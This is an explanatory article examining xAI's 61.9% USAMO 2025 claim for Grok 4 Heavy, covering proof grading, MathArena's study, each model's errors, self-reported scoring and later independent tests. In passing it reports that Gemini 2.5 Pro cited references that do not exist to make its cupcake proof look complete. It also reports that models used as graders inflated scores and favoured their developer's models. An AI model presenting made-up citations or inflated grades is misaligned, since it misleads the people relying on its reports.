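# xAI's claim that Grok 4 Heavy scored 61.9% on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

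## What did xAI claim, and what does the test measure?

On 9 July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, released the language model Grok 4. It also released Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version that runs several copies of the model on the same question. xAI's launch post, *Grok 4* (2025), gives several test results, including the claim that Grok 4 Heavy "leads USAMO'25 with 61.9%". A chart lower on the page is labelled "Olympiad Math Proofs".

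USAMO'25 is the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a high-school contest in which every solution is a written proof. The 61.9% score stood out because of the proofs. Language models already did very well on contests that ask only for a number, but a few months earlier most of the models tested on these same six problems had earned under 5% of the marks. People working for MathArena graded those earlier attempts. MathArena is a project of ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT that tests models on newly released mathematics contests.

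### The contest

The USAMO is the final round of the Mathematical Association of America's (MAA) high school competitions. Students qualify through two earlier rounds, the multiple-choice AMC 12 and the harder AIME. For 2025, the qualifying index was a student's AMC 12 score plus ten times their AIME score, according to the MAA's *2025 USAMO and USAJMO Thresholds Now Available* (2025). *Report on the 54th Annual USA Mathematical Olympiad*, by Bajnok, Berman and Treviño, records that 308 students took the contest on 19 and 20 March 2025, with three problems and four and a half hours each day.

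All six problems require a proof, which is a complete written argument. Graders mark each one from 0 to 7, for a maximum of 42 points. An incomplete proof can earn partial credit. The research group Epoch AI writes in *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* that graders usually give 1 or 2 points for a meaningful step that is still far from a solution, and 5 or 6 for a nearly complete solution with small flaws.

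Few of the students' solutions received marks in the middle of the scale. Of the 1,533 solutions they submitted across the six problems, three quarters earned either 0 or 7, and fewer than 2% earned a 3 or a 4, according to counts from Bajnok and colleagues. Difficulty varied a lot between problems, with 196 students getting full marks on Problem 4, a geometry question, and seven on Problem 6. The average total works out to about 14.5 points. Students who score at least 14 points but don't win a medal receive an honorable mention, according to MAA's *2025 USAMO Awardees* (2025).

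On this scale 61.9% is 26 points out of 42, which would put a student far above the average. It could be the total from a single run through the six problems or the average of several runs. In xAI's chart, standard Grok 4 scored 37.5%, or 15.75 points. Since graders award whole points, xAI must have averaged something to get that, perhaps four attempts totalling 63 points. xAI may well have scored Grok 4 Heavy the same way, in which case 26 is an average that happens to be a whole number. A score of 26 could come from three perfect proofs and a nearly complete fourth, or from partial credit spread over more problems.

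### Final answers and proofs

By contrast, the AIME, the round before the USAMO, has 15 questions to be answered in three hours, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, according to the MAA. A few lines of code can mark the answers, but a correct number doesn't show whether the solver's reasoning was sound or whether they guessed from a pattern.

Problem 5 of the 2025 USAMO shows how much that can matter. It concerns the expression

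$$\frac{\binom{n}{0}^{k}+\binom{n}{1}^{k}+\cdots+\binom{n}{n}^{k}}{n+1}$$

and the task is to find which positive whole numbers $k$ make it come out whole, whatever positive whole number one picks for $n$. The answer is the even numbers. Half of this takes a minute: with $n=2$ the expression becomes $(2+2^k)/3$, which is never whole when $k$ is odd. Trying a few even values suggests the other half. In a final-answer contest "all even $k$" would earn full marks at this point. On the USAMO the real work is still to come, namely a proof that $n+1$ divides the sum for every $n$ whenever $k$ is even. Of the 286 students who submitted a solution, 129 got exactly 1 point, many of them presumably for the easy half, and 74 got all 7.

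A grader therefore has to read each proof, follow a possibly unfamiliar approach, and decide whether a skipped step is routine or is the whole difficulty of the problem. The USAMO publishes no standard solutions or grading schemes (written rules for how many points each step earns), according to *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025), the report on MathArena's test. MathArena wrote its own schemes using solutions from the Art of Problem Solving forums, after its graders had checked them. All four graders had been on a national olympiad team or in the last stage of selection for one. They practised on three problems from the 2024 contest, and two graders independently marked each solution.

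Petrov and colleagues also had three language models grade the proofs, giving each the marking scheme and a verified solution. Two of the models consistently overrated the proofs, by a factor of up to 22. The third came closer to the human marks but favoured solutions by models from its own developer. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that for the 2026 contest, MathArena ran an automated grader first and its team then reviewed every solution by hand.

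Two further precautions make a score like this more trustworthy. One is blind grading, in which the graders don't know which model wrote a solution. The other is guarding against contamination, which occurs when the test problems or their solutions are in a model's training data or are used to tune it. MathArena did this by running its first batch of models within hours of the problems' release. Grok 4 came out sixteen weeks after the contest, when worked solutions had been on public forums for months. The newsletter article *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* points out that xAI did not disclose when Grok 4's training data ended. An outsider therefore could not rule out contamination using what xAI published at launch, though none of this is evidence that Grok 4 had seen the problems.

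### How Grok 4 Heavy works

xAI attributes the Heavy version to "parallel test-time compute", which is extra computation at the moment of answering, as opposed to during training. The point of it, in the company's account, is to let the model pursue several hypotheses at once. Musk gave more detail on the launch livestream, of which there is a machine transcript in Metacast's *Elon Musk's Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025). Several agents (copies of the model) work on the task independently, then compare their work and put forward what they think is the best result. He likened this to a study group. A majority vote would not do, he said, because often only one agent finds the trick, and it then has to share that with the others. The whole procedure uses roughly ten times the computation of a single agent.

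Voting would be hard to apply to proofs. Ten copies of a model can agree on a number such as 204, but they would write ten different proofs, and the system has to judge which of them is correct. xAI did not explain how the agents make that judgement. This omission matters because the models in MathArena's experiment marked proofs generously.

Both versions of Grok 4 had the same training, and xAI credited much of the improvement to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour led to attempts that pass a check. xAI ran it on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 graphics processors, with more than ten times the computation it had used before. The tasks were "verifiable", at first mostly in mathematics and code and later in many other domains. Competition questions with whole-number answers suit this method very well, but no simple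 check can confirm a proof in ordinary prose. Epoch AI considers this the likely reason that models had lagged on hard proof problems. The training xAI described therefore makes the perfect score on the 2025 AIME that its launch charts also showed fairly unsurprising. It gives much less reason to expect 26 points on the USAMO, except to the extent that skill at finding answers carries over to writing proofs.

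### The other scores in the chart

Weights & Biases' *xAI launches Grok 4*, published the day after the launch, lists all five USAMO scores that xAI displayed and confirms the 37.5% for standard Grok 4. It attributes 49.4% to Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, which must be a mistake, since Google had announced that score in May for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think. Beebom's *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think* (2025) reports the 49.4% from Google's presentation, along with 34.5% for the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro.

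| Model | Score in xAI's chart | Points out of 42 | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Heavy | 61.9% | 26 | xAI |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think | 49.4% | 20.75 | Matches Google's May announcement |
| Grok 4 | 37.5% | 15.75 | xAI |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.5% | 14.5 | Matches Google's May announcement |
| OpenAI's o3 | 21.7% | 9.1 | Matches MathArena's result |

Only the o3 figure agrees with MathArena's published results. MathArena's graders gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 10.3 points, about a quarter of the total, but xAI's chart shows just over a third. The difference may be partly due to the model version. Google had released a significant update to Gemini 2.5 Pro earlier in May, according to Neowin's *Google announces Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think* (2025), and MathArena may have tested the older version. Different grading may also explain part of it. Google graded Deep Think internally,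 as Epoch AI notes, so the chart presents marks from at least three sets of graders as a single measurement.

The systems also differ in how much computation they use for each answer. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes Deep Think as exploring several lines of thought in parallel and critiquing them before answering. Grok 4 Heavy works similarly, so Deep Think is its closest comparison, while standard Grok 4 is better compared with o3 and the ordinary Gemini. Heavy leads Deep Think by 5.25 points out of 42. Differences in grading could account for a gap that size. If one grader gave a flawed proof 6 points because it was nearly complete, and a stricter grader gave it 2 because only the first step was useful, two such disagreements would add up to 8 points, more than Heavy's lead.

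### What xAI left out

The 61.9% score is self-reported. xAI produced it and, as Epoch AI later reported, also did the grading. Self-reporting was normal in the industry, and Google had done the same in May, but it makes the details of the procedure more important. The text of xAI's post doesn't identify the grader or the grading scheme. It also doesn't give the number of attempts, so a reader can't tell whether the score is an average or a best result. The post doesn't include the proofs or link to them.

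It also leaves open whether Grok 4 Heavy could run code or search the web during the test. Web search matters more for the USAMO, because a model that can search could find a published solution. xAI gave more detail about other results in the same post. It reported its score on Vending-Bench, a simulated business task, as an average over five runs, and it marked which results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, used Python and internet tools. In the listing by Weights & Biases, several of the AIME scores are marked "no tool", but none of the USAMO scores are.

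Nothing in the text of the launch post, the labels on the chart or the livestream supports the claim in some descriptions of the 61.9% that it followed MathArena's style of human grading. In the Metacast transcript of the livestream, a presenter going through the benchmark slides mentions the USAMO in passing, at the end of a list of tests on which Grok 4 often had "a very large leap" over the next best model, and does not explain how it was graded. The software developer Simon Willison, writing when the model came out, could not find a written version of the results from xAI, so early accounts had little besides the slides to rely on.

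The idea may have come from aggregator sites. LLM Stats, which collects benchmark scores, ranks Grok 4 Heavy first on the 2025 USAMO with 0.619 and directs readers to MathArena's paper for the methodology and evaluation criteria. That paper predates Grok 4, and the only xAI model in it is Grok 3, which averaged 2 points out of 42, but readers would reasonably assume from the link that Grok 4 Heavy was graded by MathArena's criteria.

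## How had earlier models done on the same problems?

On 27 March 2025, a week after the contest, the MathArena team posted the first version of *Proof or Bluff?*, in which every model it had tested earned less than 5% of the marks. By July, MathArena had graded newer models at 19% to 25%, so the March result, though usually cited as background to xAI's 61.9%, was out of date.

MathArena used the same prompt to tell every model that human judges would grade the answer and that skipping important steps would lower the grade. Each model attempted each problem four times, and its score is the average over all attempts, so it reflects a typical single run. Grok 4 Heavy, by contrast, compares several attempts internally before it answers.

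The latest version of the study covers eleven models and 264 proofs. The judges were completely blind to which model they were marking only in the first batch, and not when Petrov and colleagues added models later. *MathArena* (2025), the project's paper on all its contests, nevertheless describes the solutions as anonymised.

### What earned a mark

Petrov and colleagues print the scheme they used to divide the seven points for Problem 1. In that problem, $k$ and $d$ are fixed positive whole numbers, and the task is to prove that every digit of $n^k$ in base $2n$ is greater than $d$ once the odd number $n$ is large enough. For example, if $n=11$ and $k=3$, then $n^k$ is 1331, and its digits in base 22 are 2, 16 and 11.

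A solution earns 1 point for a formula for the digit in position $i$, counting from 0 at the right:

$$a_i=\left\lfloor \frac{n^k}{(2n)^i}\right\rfloor \bmod 2n$$

The next step is worth 3 points. It swaps the order of rounding down and taking the remainder:

$$a_i=\left\lfloor \frac{n^k \bmod (2n)^{i+1}}{(2n)^i}\right\rfloor$$

This form is much easier to bound, and doing so earns 2 more points. Both $n^k$ and $(2n)^{i+1}$ are multiples of $n^{i+1}$, so the remainder is too, and it can't be zero because $n$ is odd. The remainder is therefore at least $n^{i+1}$, so the digit is at least $\lfloor n/2^i\rfloor$. The last point is for naming a large enough threshold, such as $2^{k-1}(d+1)$, and showing that $n^k$ has at most $k$ digits, so that $i$ never exceeds $k-1$.

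The proof fits in a paragraph once the solver sees the swap. A model that wrote down the digit formula and then argued loosely for several pages would get 1 point.

### The scores

The table compares the models' USAMO totals, from the latest version of the study, with their scores on the 2025 AIME, where only the final answer counts. The AIME scores for xAI's Grok 3 and the May version of DeepSeek-R1 (from the Chinese company DeepSeek) come from a Google DeepMind comparison page. The other four AIME scores come from *MathArena*.

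| Model | USAMO 2025, out of 42 | As a percentage | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 12.6 | 30.0% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 24.5% | 87.5% |
| o3 | 9.1 | 21.7% | 89.2% |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 19.0% | 91.7% |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 4.8% | 77.3% |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 2.1% | 86.7% |

OpenAI's o3-mini scored about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro on the AIME, and above the 84.4% that *MathArena* gives for the top 1% of human entrants, but it earned less than one point out of 42 for its proofs. The best model in the table scored below the 14 points needed for an honorable mention from the MAA, while the median student scored 15. *MathArena* warns against reading too much into the comparison with students, because everyone who sits the USAMO has already done very well on the AIME.

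Across the ten models for which *MathArena* breaks down the scores by problem, more than nine tenths of the points came from Problems 1 and 4, the opening problems of the two days. The totals in this breakdown differ by a tenth or two from the later ones in the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 6.5 out of 7 on Problem 1, 3.5 on Problem 4 and 0.1 on the other four problems combined. The same averages for o3 were 4.0, 4.4 and 0.8. Grok 3's 2 points all came from Problem 1.

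Shortly before Grok 4's launch, Epoch AI summarized the data by saying that models could solve Problems 1 and 4 "but not the rest". After inspecting the solutions, its writer thought the models had got their few points on the other problems by chance, and did not count those points as signs of progress.

Some of the score differences between models are too small to be statistically significant. With six problems and four attempts at each, *MathArena* could show with 95% confidence only that Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 belonged in the top three of its ten models. It could not rank any of the bottom seven above another, so Grok 3's lead over o3-mini may be due to chance. Models that cost more to run did not reliably score higher. For example, o1-pro cost about $51 and scored 1.2 points, while o4-mini cost 55 cents and scored 8.1.

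### From under 5% to 30%

The study's main result changed as the team added models. In the 30 April version, Petrov and colleagues reported 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and less than 5% for all the others. *MathArena*, from May, included o3 and o4-mini and listed three models at 19% to 24%. In a September version, the May release of DeepSeek-R1 had the best score, 30%, and most models were still below 5%.

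The early models had not improved. The four that scored well were new models released after the contest. The Gemini version is dated 25 March, five days after the second day of the USAMO, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April, and the DeepSeek version is dated 28 May. The study's best-known safeguard, running the models within hours of the problems' release, therefore applies only to the low scores. The high scores are also the ones that the judges gave without full blinding.

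Contamination probably doesn't explain Gemini's result, since Google DeepMind lists January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff of the June version of the same model. Contamination is harder to rule out for a model released months after the contest. *MathArena* gives some idea of how large the effect can be on final-answer tests. Most models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the 2024 AIME, which had been online for a year, than their results on the 2025 AIME would predict. Nobody has a comparable estimate for proofs.

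The size of xAI's claimed advance depends on which earlier result it is compared with. A score of 61.9% is more than twelve times the 5% from March, under four months earlier, and double or a little more than double the scores of the best models that MathArena had graded. Even the second comparison is indirect, because the study includes neither version of Grok 4.

### How the proofs failed

Petrov and colleagues illustrate four kinds of error: faulty logic, unjustified assumptions, a lack of creativity, and slips in algebra or arithmetic. They also found habits that they attribute to how developers train the models. One was generalising from a special case, as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did in an attempt at Problem 2.

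Problem 2 concerns a polynomial $P$ of degree $n$ with real coefficients, a nonzero constant term and no repeated roots. For some $k$ smaller than $n$, every divisor of $P$ of degree $k$ has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that $P$ has a nonreal root. A natural plan is to assume that all the roots are real and look for a contradiction by finding $k$ of them that are the roots of a divisor with no zero coefficient.

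Flash Thinking followed this plan but chose the roots itself, as $1, 2, \ldots, n$. It then took the divisor

$$(x-1)(x-2)\cdots(x-k)$$

whose coefficients alternate in sign and are never zero. That is a correct contradiction for this one polynomial, and the model declared the theorem proved for all of them. The choice of roots had removed the difficulty. When all the roots are positive, nothing can cancel. With roots of both signs it can, as in $(x-1)(x+1)=x^2-1$, which has no $x$ term. A real proof has to show that some choice of $k$ roots always avoids this. To a reader who doesn't stop at the words "choose specific real roots", the argument looks complete.

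Two other failures came on Problem 5, which was to find the powers $k$ that make an expression an integer. QwQ, an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen team, reached the correct answer, all even numbers. Its solution then treated a boxed answer as required, although MathArena's prompt didn't ask for one, and boxed the number 2. This error may have come from training on questions where a program checks a single boxed number. DeepSeek-R1 tested $k=4$ with $n=7$ and miscalculated the sum of the fourth powers as 1,894,391. It ruled out $k=4$ because that number is not divisible by 8, but the correct sum, 3,395,016, is.

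Gemini 2.5 Pro's characteristic fault was inventing references. In all four of its attempts at Problem 6, which is about dividing cupcakes fairly around a circle, it cited works that the judges could not find, including a paper with an emoji in its title. The "known result" it took from that paper is essentially the problem itself without the condition that each group of cupcakes be consecutive, so a grader who accepted the citation would have little left to object to.

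Earlier models made 44 attempts at Problem 4, the geometry question that most of the students solved, and nine were correct. All nine used algebraic brute force, with no geometric insight. Epoch AI describes the usual method as converting the figure to coordinates and working through pages of equations, which is valid but normally too slow for a person in an exam.

### Why the grader matters

Flawed proofs that read well are hard for automatic graders to score. Two of the language models that Petrov and colleagues tried as judges overrated the proofs by a factor of up to 22, even with a sample of completed grading and an instruction to check that every step was present and rigorous.

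A ratio that large is possible only when the human mark is close to zero. If a set of six proofs deserves 1 point, a grader that inflates the mark by a factor of 22 gives it 22 out of 42, or 52%. So the factor can't be used to correct a score like 61.9%, and it doesn't imply that xAI's figure was inflated. But a language model grading alone can give around half marks to work that experts consider almost worthless. Because the grader of xAI's score was unknown at launch, readers couldn't tell whether the score contained this kind of error.

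The team also tested the automatic judges for favouritism by measuring how far each one's marks exceeded the human marks, separately for OpenAI's models and for all others. It then shuffled the labels 10,000 times to see how big a gap would arise by chance. MathArena later allowed for such judges' tendency to mark generously. For the 2026 contest, it used three language models as graders and kept the lowest mark when they agreed to within two points, according to Intelligibberish's *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026*.

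Scores can differ widely even when humans do the grading. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a later Google DeepMind study, reports a score of 52.4% for o3 on the same six problems, more than twice MathArena's figure.

### The record xAI claimed to beat

The highest published score before Grok 4 Heavy's was Google's 49.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think, in May 2025. The text of Google's announcement, a blog post also titled *Gemini 2.5*, mentions an "impressive score" on the USAMO but gives no number, so the figure here comes from press reports such as Neowin's.

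On a June copy of its product page, Google DeepMind says that "All Gemini results come from our runs" and names MathArena's website as its source for the USAMO. Google most likely took its competitors' scores from MathArena and produced Deep Think's itself, but a quick reader could easily think MathArena had graded Deep Think. Outsiders couldn't check Deep Think's score at the time, because Google opened an experimental version only in June, to trusted testers and advanced users, according to its technical report *Gemini 2.5*.

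Google announced that Deep Think had solved Problem 2, the one on which Flash Thinking had generalised from a single polynomial. Epoch AI rates this as a medium-difficulty problem that takes careful use of background knowledge but no great creativity. Deep Think's score of 49.4% is 20.75 points, and full marks on Problems 1, 2 and 4 would be 21, so it may have solved those three almost every time and no others. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that Deep Think's success on Problem 2 was not very surprising, because o3-mini had already seemed in March to have most of what the problem required.

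Problems 1, 2 and 4 were worth 21 points in total, so at least 5 of Grok 4 Heavy's 26 points had to come from Problems 3, 5 and 6. The ten models in *MathArena*'s breakdown had averaged about a quarter of a point out of 21 on those three.

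## What lay behind the 61.9%?

xAI later told Epoch AI privately where those extra points came from. It had paid the research group to evaluate Grok 4's mathematics, and Epoch AI kept full editorial control over the report, which criticises parts of xAI's launch post. Google commissioned a similar evaluation on the same terms, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*.

The payment is probably a smaller problem than the limited access. Outside testers could not use Grok 4 Heavy through an API, and the version on xAI's website searched the web so readily that it often found published write-ups of the problems. xAI suggested running standard Grok 4 several times and taking the best answer as a rough substitute. For the USAMO, Epoch AI's writer relied on xAI's account of the scores and on xAI's top-rated solutions to three of the problems. The score breakdown, like the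 61.9%, is therefore self-reported, although an outsider read some of the proofs.

### The breakdown by problem

According to xAI, Heavy reliably solved both easy problems and one medium problem, and sometimes earned 5 or 6 points on the two hard ones. Epoch AI says that Google's Deep Think had already solved the medium problem, so it must be Problem 2, though Epoch AI doesn't give its number. The table compares these results with the students' marks, as counted by Bajnok and colleagues.

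| Problem | Difficulty | Heavy's result, according to xAI | Students who submitted | Students with 7 | Students with 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (digits) | Easy | Solved reliably | 308 | 161 | 28 |
| 2 (polynomial) | Medium | Solved reliably | 272 | 44 | 32 |
| 3 (cities) | Hard | 5 or 6 some of the time | 185 | 18 | 5 |
| 4 (geometry) | Easy | Solved reliably | 294 | 196 | 25 |
| 5 (binomial sum) | Medium | Not mentioned | 286 | 74 | 13 |
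| 6 (cupcakes) | Hard | 5 or 6 some of the time | 188 | 7 | 0 |

"Reliably" and "some of the time" only make sense if xAI ran the model on each problem more than once, so the 26 points are more likely an average than a single run's score. Three full solutions account for 21 of them. If an attempt at a hard problem earned either 5.5 points or nothing, Heavy would have needed to succeed in about 45% of those attempts to average the other 5 points. The rate drops to about 36% if it usually got the 1 point on Problem 5 for ruling out odd values of $k$.

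Problem 2 concerns a polynomial whose divisors of a certain degree all have a zero coefficient. Chen (2025), in *USAMO 2025 Solution Notes*, gives a proof that is short for anyone who knows the right fact. Suppose that all $n$ roots are real. It is enough to consider the $n$ divisors of degree $n-1$, each of which leaves out one root. Each has a zero coefficient in one of only $n-2$ possible positions, so two of them must have a zero in the same position. A line of algebra then shows that removing both omitted roots leaves a polynomial with two consecutive zero coefficients. A standard calculus argument shows that this is impossible when the roots are all real and distinct.

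Epoch AI found Heavy's solution substantially similar to Deep Think's, which Google had already published. The two models may have found the same natural approach. Still, Deep Think was the only other model known to have solved this problem, so Epoch AI counted the solution as notable and looked for evidence of anything new in the hard problems.

### Alice, Bob and the cities

In Problem 3, Alice and Bob play a game. Alice chooses two points $P$ and $Q$ and a set $S$ of points in the plane, which together fix a rule for building roads. Bob then marks infinitely many cities, each more than one unit from every other, with no three on a line. A road joins cities $A$ and $B$ only if every other city is in a permitted position relative to them, as determined by $S$. Alice wins if the roads link all the cities and no two roads cross. The task is to decide who can always win, and prove it.

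Alice can do this by taking $S$ to be everything outside the circle with diameter $PQ$. A road then joins two cities exactly when no other city lies inside or on the circle whose diameter is the segment between them. Mathematicians call the resulting network a Gabriel graph.

It's fairly easy to show that the roads never cross. If two did, they would be the diagonals of a four-sided figure with cities at its corners. Some corner would have an angle of at least 90 degrees, so it would lie inside or on the circle whose diameter is the diagonal joining its two neighbours, and the rule would have blocked that road.

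Showing that the roads link all the cities takes more care. Suppose no route leads from city $A$ to city $B$. They have no direct road, so some city $C$ lies inside or on their circle. $C$ can't have routes to both $A$ and $B$, because those routes would connect $A$ to $B$. So $C$ has no route to at least one of them, say $A$, and $C$ is closer to $A$ than $B$ is. Applying the same argument to $A$ and $C$ gives a still closer pair with no route between them, and so on.

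With finitely many cities the proof could stop here, because there are only finitely many distances and they can't keep getting shorter. With infinitely many cities they can, for example as 2.1, 2.01, 2.001 and so on. What rescues the proof is the right angle. Since the angle at $C$ is at least 90 degrees and cities are more than one unit apart,

$$AC^2 \le AB^2 - CB^2 < AB^2 - 1.$$

The squared distance falls by more than 1 at every step. If $A$ and $B$ are 3 units apart, it starts at 9 and would be below 1 after eight steps, which Bob's spacing rule forbids.

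Heavy's solution used Gabriel graphs, and Epoch AI judged that it got further than any other model's. But it contained at least one mistake, an inference that is valid only if Bob places a finite number of cities. Epoch AI doesn't say which inference this was. It was most likely in the proof that the roads link all the cities, since the argument about crossings doesn't depend on how many cities there are.

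An example in Chen's notes shows why the mistake matters. It uses a stricter rule, which blocks a road whenever it would be the longest side of a triangle with some third city. With finitely many cities, the same argument about shrinking distances shows that the network is always connected, but with infinitely many it may not be. Chen describes two endless rows of cities, with the distances between neighbours shrinking slightly along the way. Every possible road between the rows is the longest side of some triangle, so no road joins them. An argument that ignores the difference between finite and infinite would therefore wrongly conclude that this network is connected.

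Heavy's network was correct, and if the gap was in the descending distances, one inequality repairs it. If that was the only gap, a mark of 5 or 6 is defensible. A stricter grader could reply that the spacing rule is used in this inequality, and that a proof without the inequality leaves out the main difficulty.

Either way, the solution was an advance on earlier attempts. Petrov and colleagues note that o3-mini and most of the other models in their study argued that Bob should win. Before Grok 4's launch, Epoch AI had found that some earlier models recognised the connection to Gabriel graphs but could not turn it into a proof. The contest's organisers probably didn't expect any student to make the connection. Epoch AI's writer therefore thought that any partial credit reflected Heavy's background knowledge more than an ability to find new ways of solving problems. *Grok 4’s Math Capabilities*,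 Epoch AI's short summary, likewise describes the solution as not "from scratch".

### Whole cupcakes and fractions

In Problem 6, cupcakes of different flavours stand in a circle, and $n$ people each give every cupcake a score. Each person can cut the circle into $n$ groups of neighbouring cupcakes so that every group is worth at least 1 to them, but different people may need different cuts. Contestants must prove that the cupcakes can be handed out so that everyone gets a share worth at least 1 by their own scores.

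Heavy translated the problem into geometry, using points in space to represent ways of assigning cupcakes to people, and then misapplied a theorem. According to Epoch AI, it proved only that fractions of cupcakes can be shared out so that everyone is satisfied. The problem requires whole cupcakes, and the writer didn't know whether the argument could be repaired.

The fractional statement, at least as Epoch AI gives it, has a one-line proof. Each person has $n$ groups, each worth at least 1 to them, so the whole circle is worth at least $n$ to them. Giving each person $1/n$ of every cupcake therefore gives everyone a share worth at least 1.

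This doesn't carry over to whole cupcakes. If there are three cupcakes, each worth 2/3 to both of two people, the total is 2, so half of every cupcake gives each person exactly 1. If the cupcakes stay whole, somebody gets at most one, worth 2/3. The example doesn't contradict the theorem, because neither person can cut this circle into two groups worth 1 each. But a correct proof has to use the condition about groups of neighbouring cupcakes, not just the totals.

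Chen's proof uses the condition throughout. He picks one person, Pip, and cuts the circle into her $n$ groups. He then tries to give each person a different group that they like, meaning one they value at 1 or more. By Hall's marriage theorem, this is possible unless some set of people collectively like fewer groups than there are people in the set. If so, he sets those people aside with the groups they like, and repeats until the matching works for everyone who remains. Pip always remains because she likes all the groups.

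The matched people leave with their cupcakes. Each remaining person values every removed group at less than 1. Removing such a group affects at most two neighbouring groups in that person's own division, and merging what is left of those two gives a group worth at least $1+1-1=1$. Each remaining person therefore loses at most one group per departure, which leaves enough groups for everyone, and the same argument applies to the smaller circle. Cupcakes move only in whole groups, so none has to be cut.

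Epoch AI's writer, who was not deeply familiar with USAMO marking standards, considered Heavy's solution to this problem weaker than its solution to the cities problem and would have been inclined to grade it more harshly. The students' marks also suggest harsher grading. Of the 188 who submitted a solution, seven got full marks, none got 5 or 6, and 178 got 0 or 1. A proof of the fractional statement alone is hard to describe as nearly complete, though it's possible that no student came as close as Heavy without finishing. xAI itself rated this solution among the highest.

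The flaws in both hard proofs are also mild evidence against the worry that Heavy had found or memorised published solutions. Chen posted complete proofs of both problems on 27 March, more than three months before the launch, and a model working from those would be unlikely to end up with fractions of cupcakes. This evidence does not cover the three problems that Heavy solved.

### How much depends on partial credit

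Suppose Heavy's solutions to Problems 1, 2 and 4 deserve their 21 points, and only the other 5 points depend on partial credit. If a stricter grader gave at most 1 point each for Problems 3 and 6 and none for Problem 5, the total would be 21 to 23 points, or 50% to 55%.

That would still be well above the 12.6 points scored by the best model in MathArena's study, but Heavy's lead over Deep Think would shrink from 5.25 points to between 0.25 and 2.25. A stricter grader might also lower Deep Think's 20.75, but probably by less, because nearly all of those points likely came from three complete solutions.

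Experts who share a grading scheme also disagree, though usually by less than this. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to these same six USAMO problems, producing 48 flawed proofs. Two experts graded the proofs and agreed exactly on 58%, within one point on 85%, and within two points on 94%. The typical (root-mean-square) difference was 1.09 points per proof. If disagreements on separate proofs are independent, two such graders' totals for three flawed proofs would typically differ by about 2 points, or 4 to 5 percentage points of a USAMO score.

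Graders who don't share a scheme may well differ more. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues wrote schemes for the experts who marked their set of 435 model-written proofs, because they consider partial credit "highly subjective and inconsistent" without a clear scheme. The choice of scheme could matter a great deal for Problem 6, the cupcake problem. Ospanov and colleagues worked from MathArena's schemes when they planted errors, and deducted most heavily for damage to the fundamental parts of a proof. One of their examples of a fundamental part is the correct definition and structure of the cupcake segments. A solution that ends with fractions of cupcakes would probably score badly under such a scheme.

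### The argument over internal grading

Epoch AI calls some of xAI's launch charts misleading, and one of its two complaints is that xAI graded the USAMO internally "without much transparency". It would ideally have outsiders grade blind, using a standardised scheme. It credits MathArena with doing this, although MathArena's judges weren't fully blind to the newer models. A company's own graders may use a different scheme or give partial credit more generously, which would make scores hard to compare between companies. If outside grading isn't possible, Epoch AI suggests that a company publish its grading guide in advance and release the model's solutions and marks afterwards.

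Epoch AI also says it doesn't mean to disparage xAI, because no developer at the time met this standard. Some had arranged for the official graders of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to mark their models' solutions to that contest. Epoch AI considered this a step in the right direction but not enough, since nobody published the marking schemes or detailed evaluations, and it wasn't clear that every developer could take part. This is a fair defence of xAI's conduct, but it doesn't make the 61.9% any more precise.

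According to a footnote in the report, xAI's scores on the AIME and the HMMT, a student-run tournament whose questions also have short final answers, were statistically indistinguishable from MathArena's independent results. That makes it less likely that xAI was careless or dishonest with its benchmarks in general. But MathArena could test only standard Grok 4, not Grok 4 Heavy. Answers on these contests are also either right or wrong, so the match doesn't show how xAI's graders would treat a proof that works for finitely many cities, or one that divides the cupcakes.

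## Did the result hold up when others tested the model?

The result held up on the six USAMO problems themselves. Google DeepMind gave them to Grok 4 Heavy on 12 July 2025, three days after the launch. DeepMind's human graders awarded the answers 32 points out of 42, or 76.2%, well above the 26 points xAI had claimed. But the same graders gave Heavy only 11.1% on 18 new problems of the same kind, which makes the USAMO score much harder to interpret.

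### DeepMind's test

The problems come from IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 proof problems that DeepMind presented in November 2025 in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. The set is modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which has the same format as the USAMO and similar difficulty. Heavy's scores come from the harder 30 problems, which make up five complete contests: the 2025 USAMO in its original wording, the 2024 IMO with the problems altered to make memorised solutions less useful, and three sets of new problems by IMO medallists.

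Each model apparently had one attempt at each problem, since the paper reports 840 solutions from 14 models. The guidelines give graders four standard marks: 7 for a correct proof, 6 for an almost correct one, 1 for partial progress and 0 for anything less. Graders could also use their judgement to give any whole number in between.

| Model | USAMO 2025 (6 problems) | Altered IMO 2024 (6) | New problems (18) |
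|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Heavy | 76.2% | 7.1% | 11.1% |
| Grok 4 | 23.8% | 16.7% | 17.5% |
| o3 | 52.4% | 4.8% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5 | 19.0% | 33.3% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.3% | 7.1% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 52.4% | 40.5% | 31.7% |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO gold version) | 69.0% | 76.2% | 61.1% |

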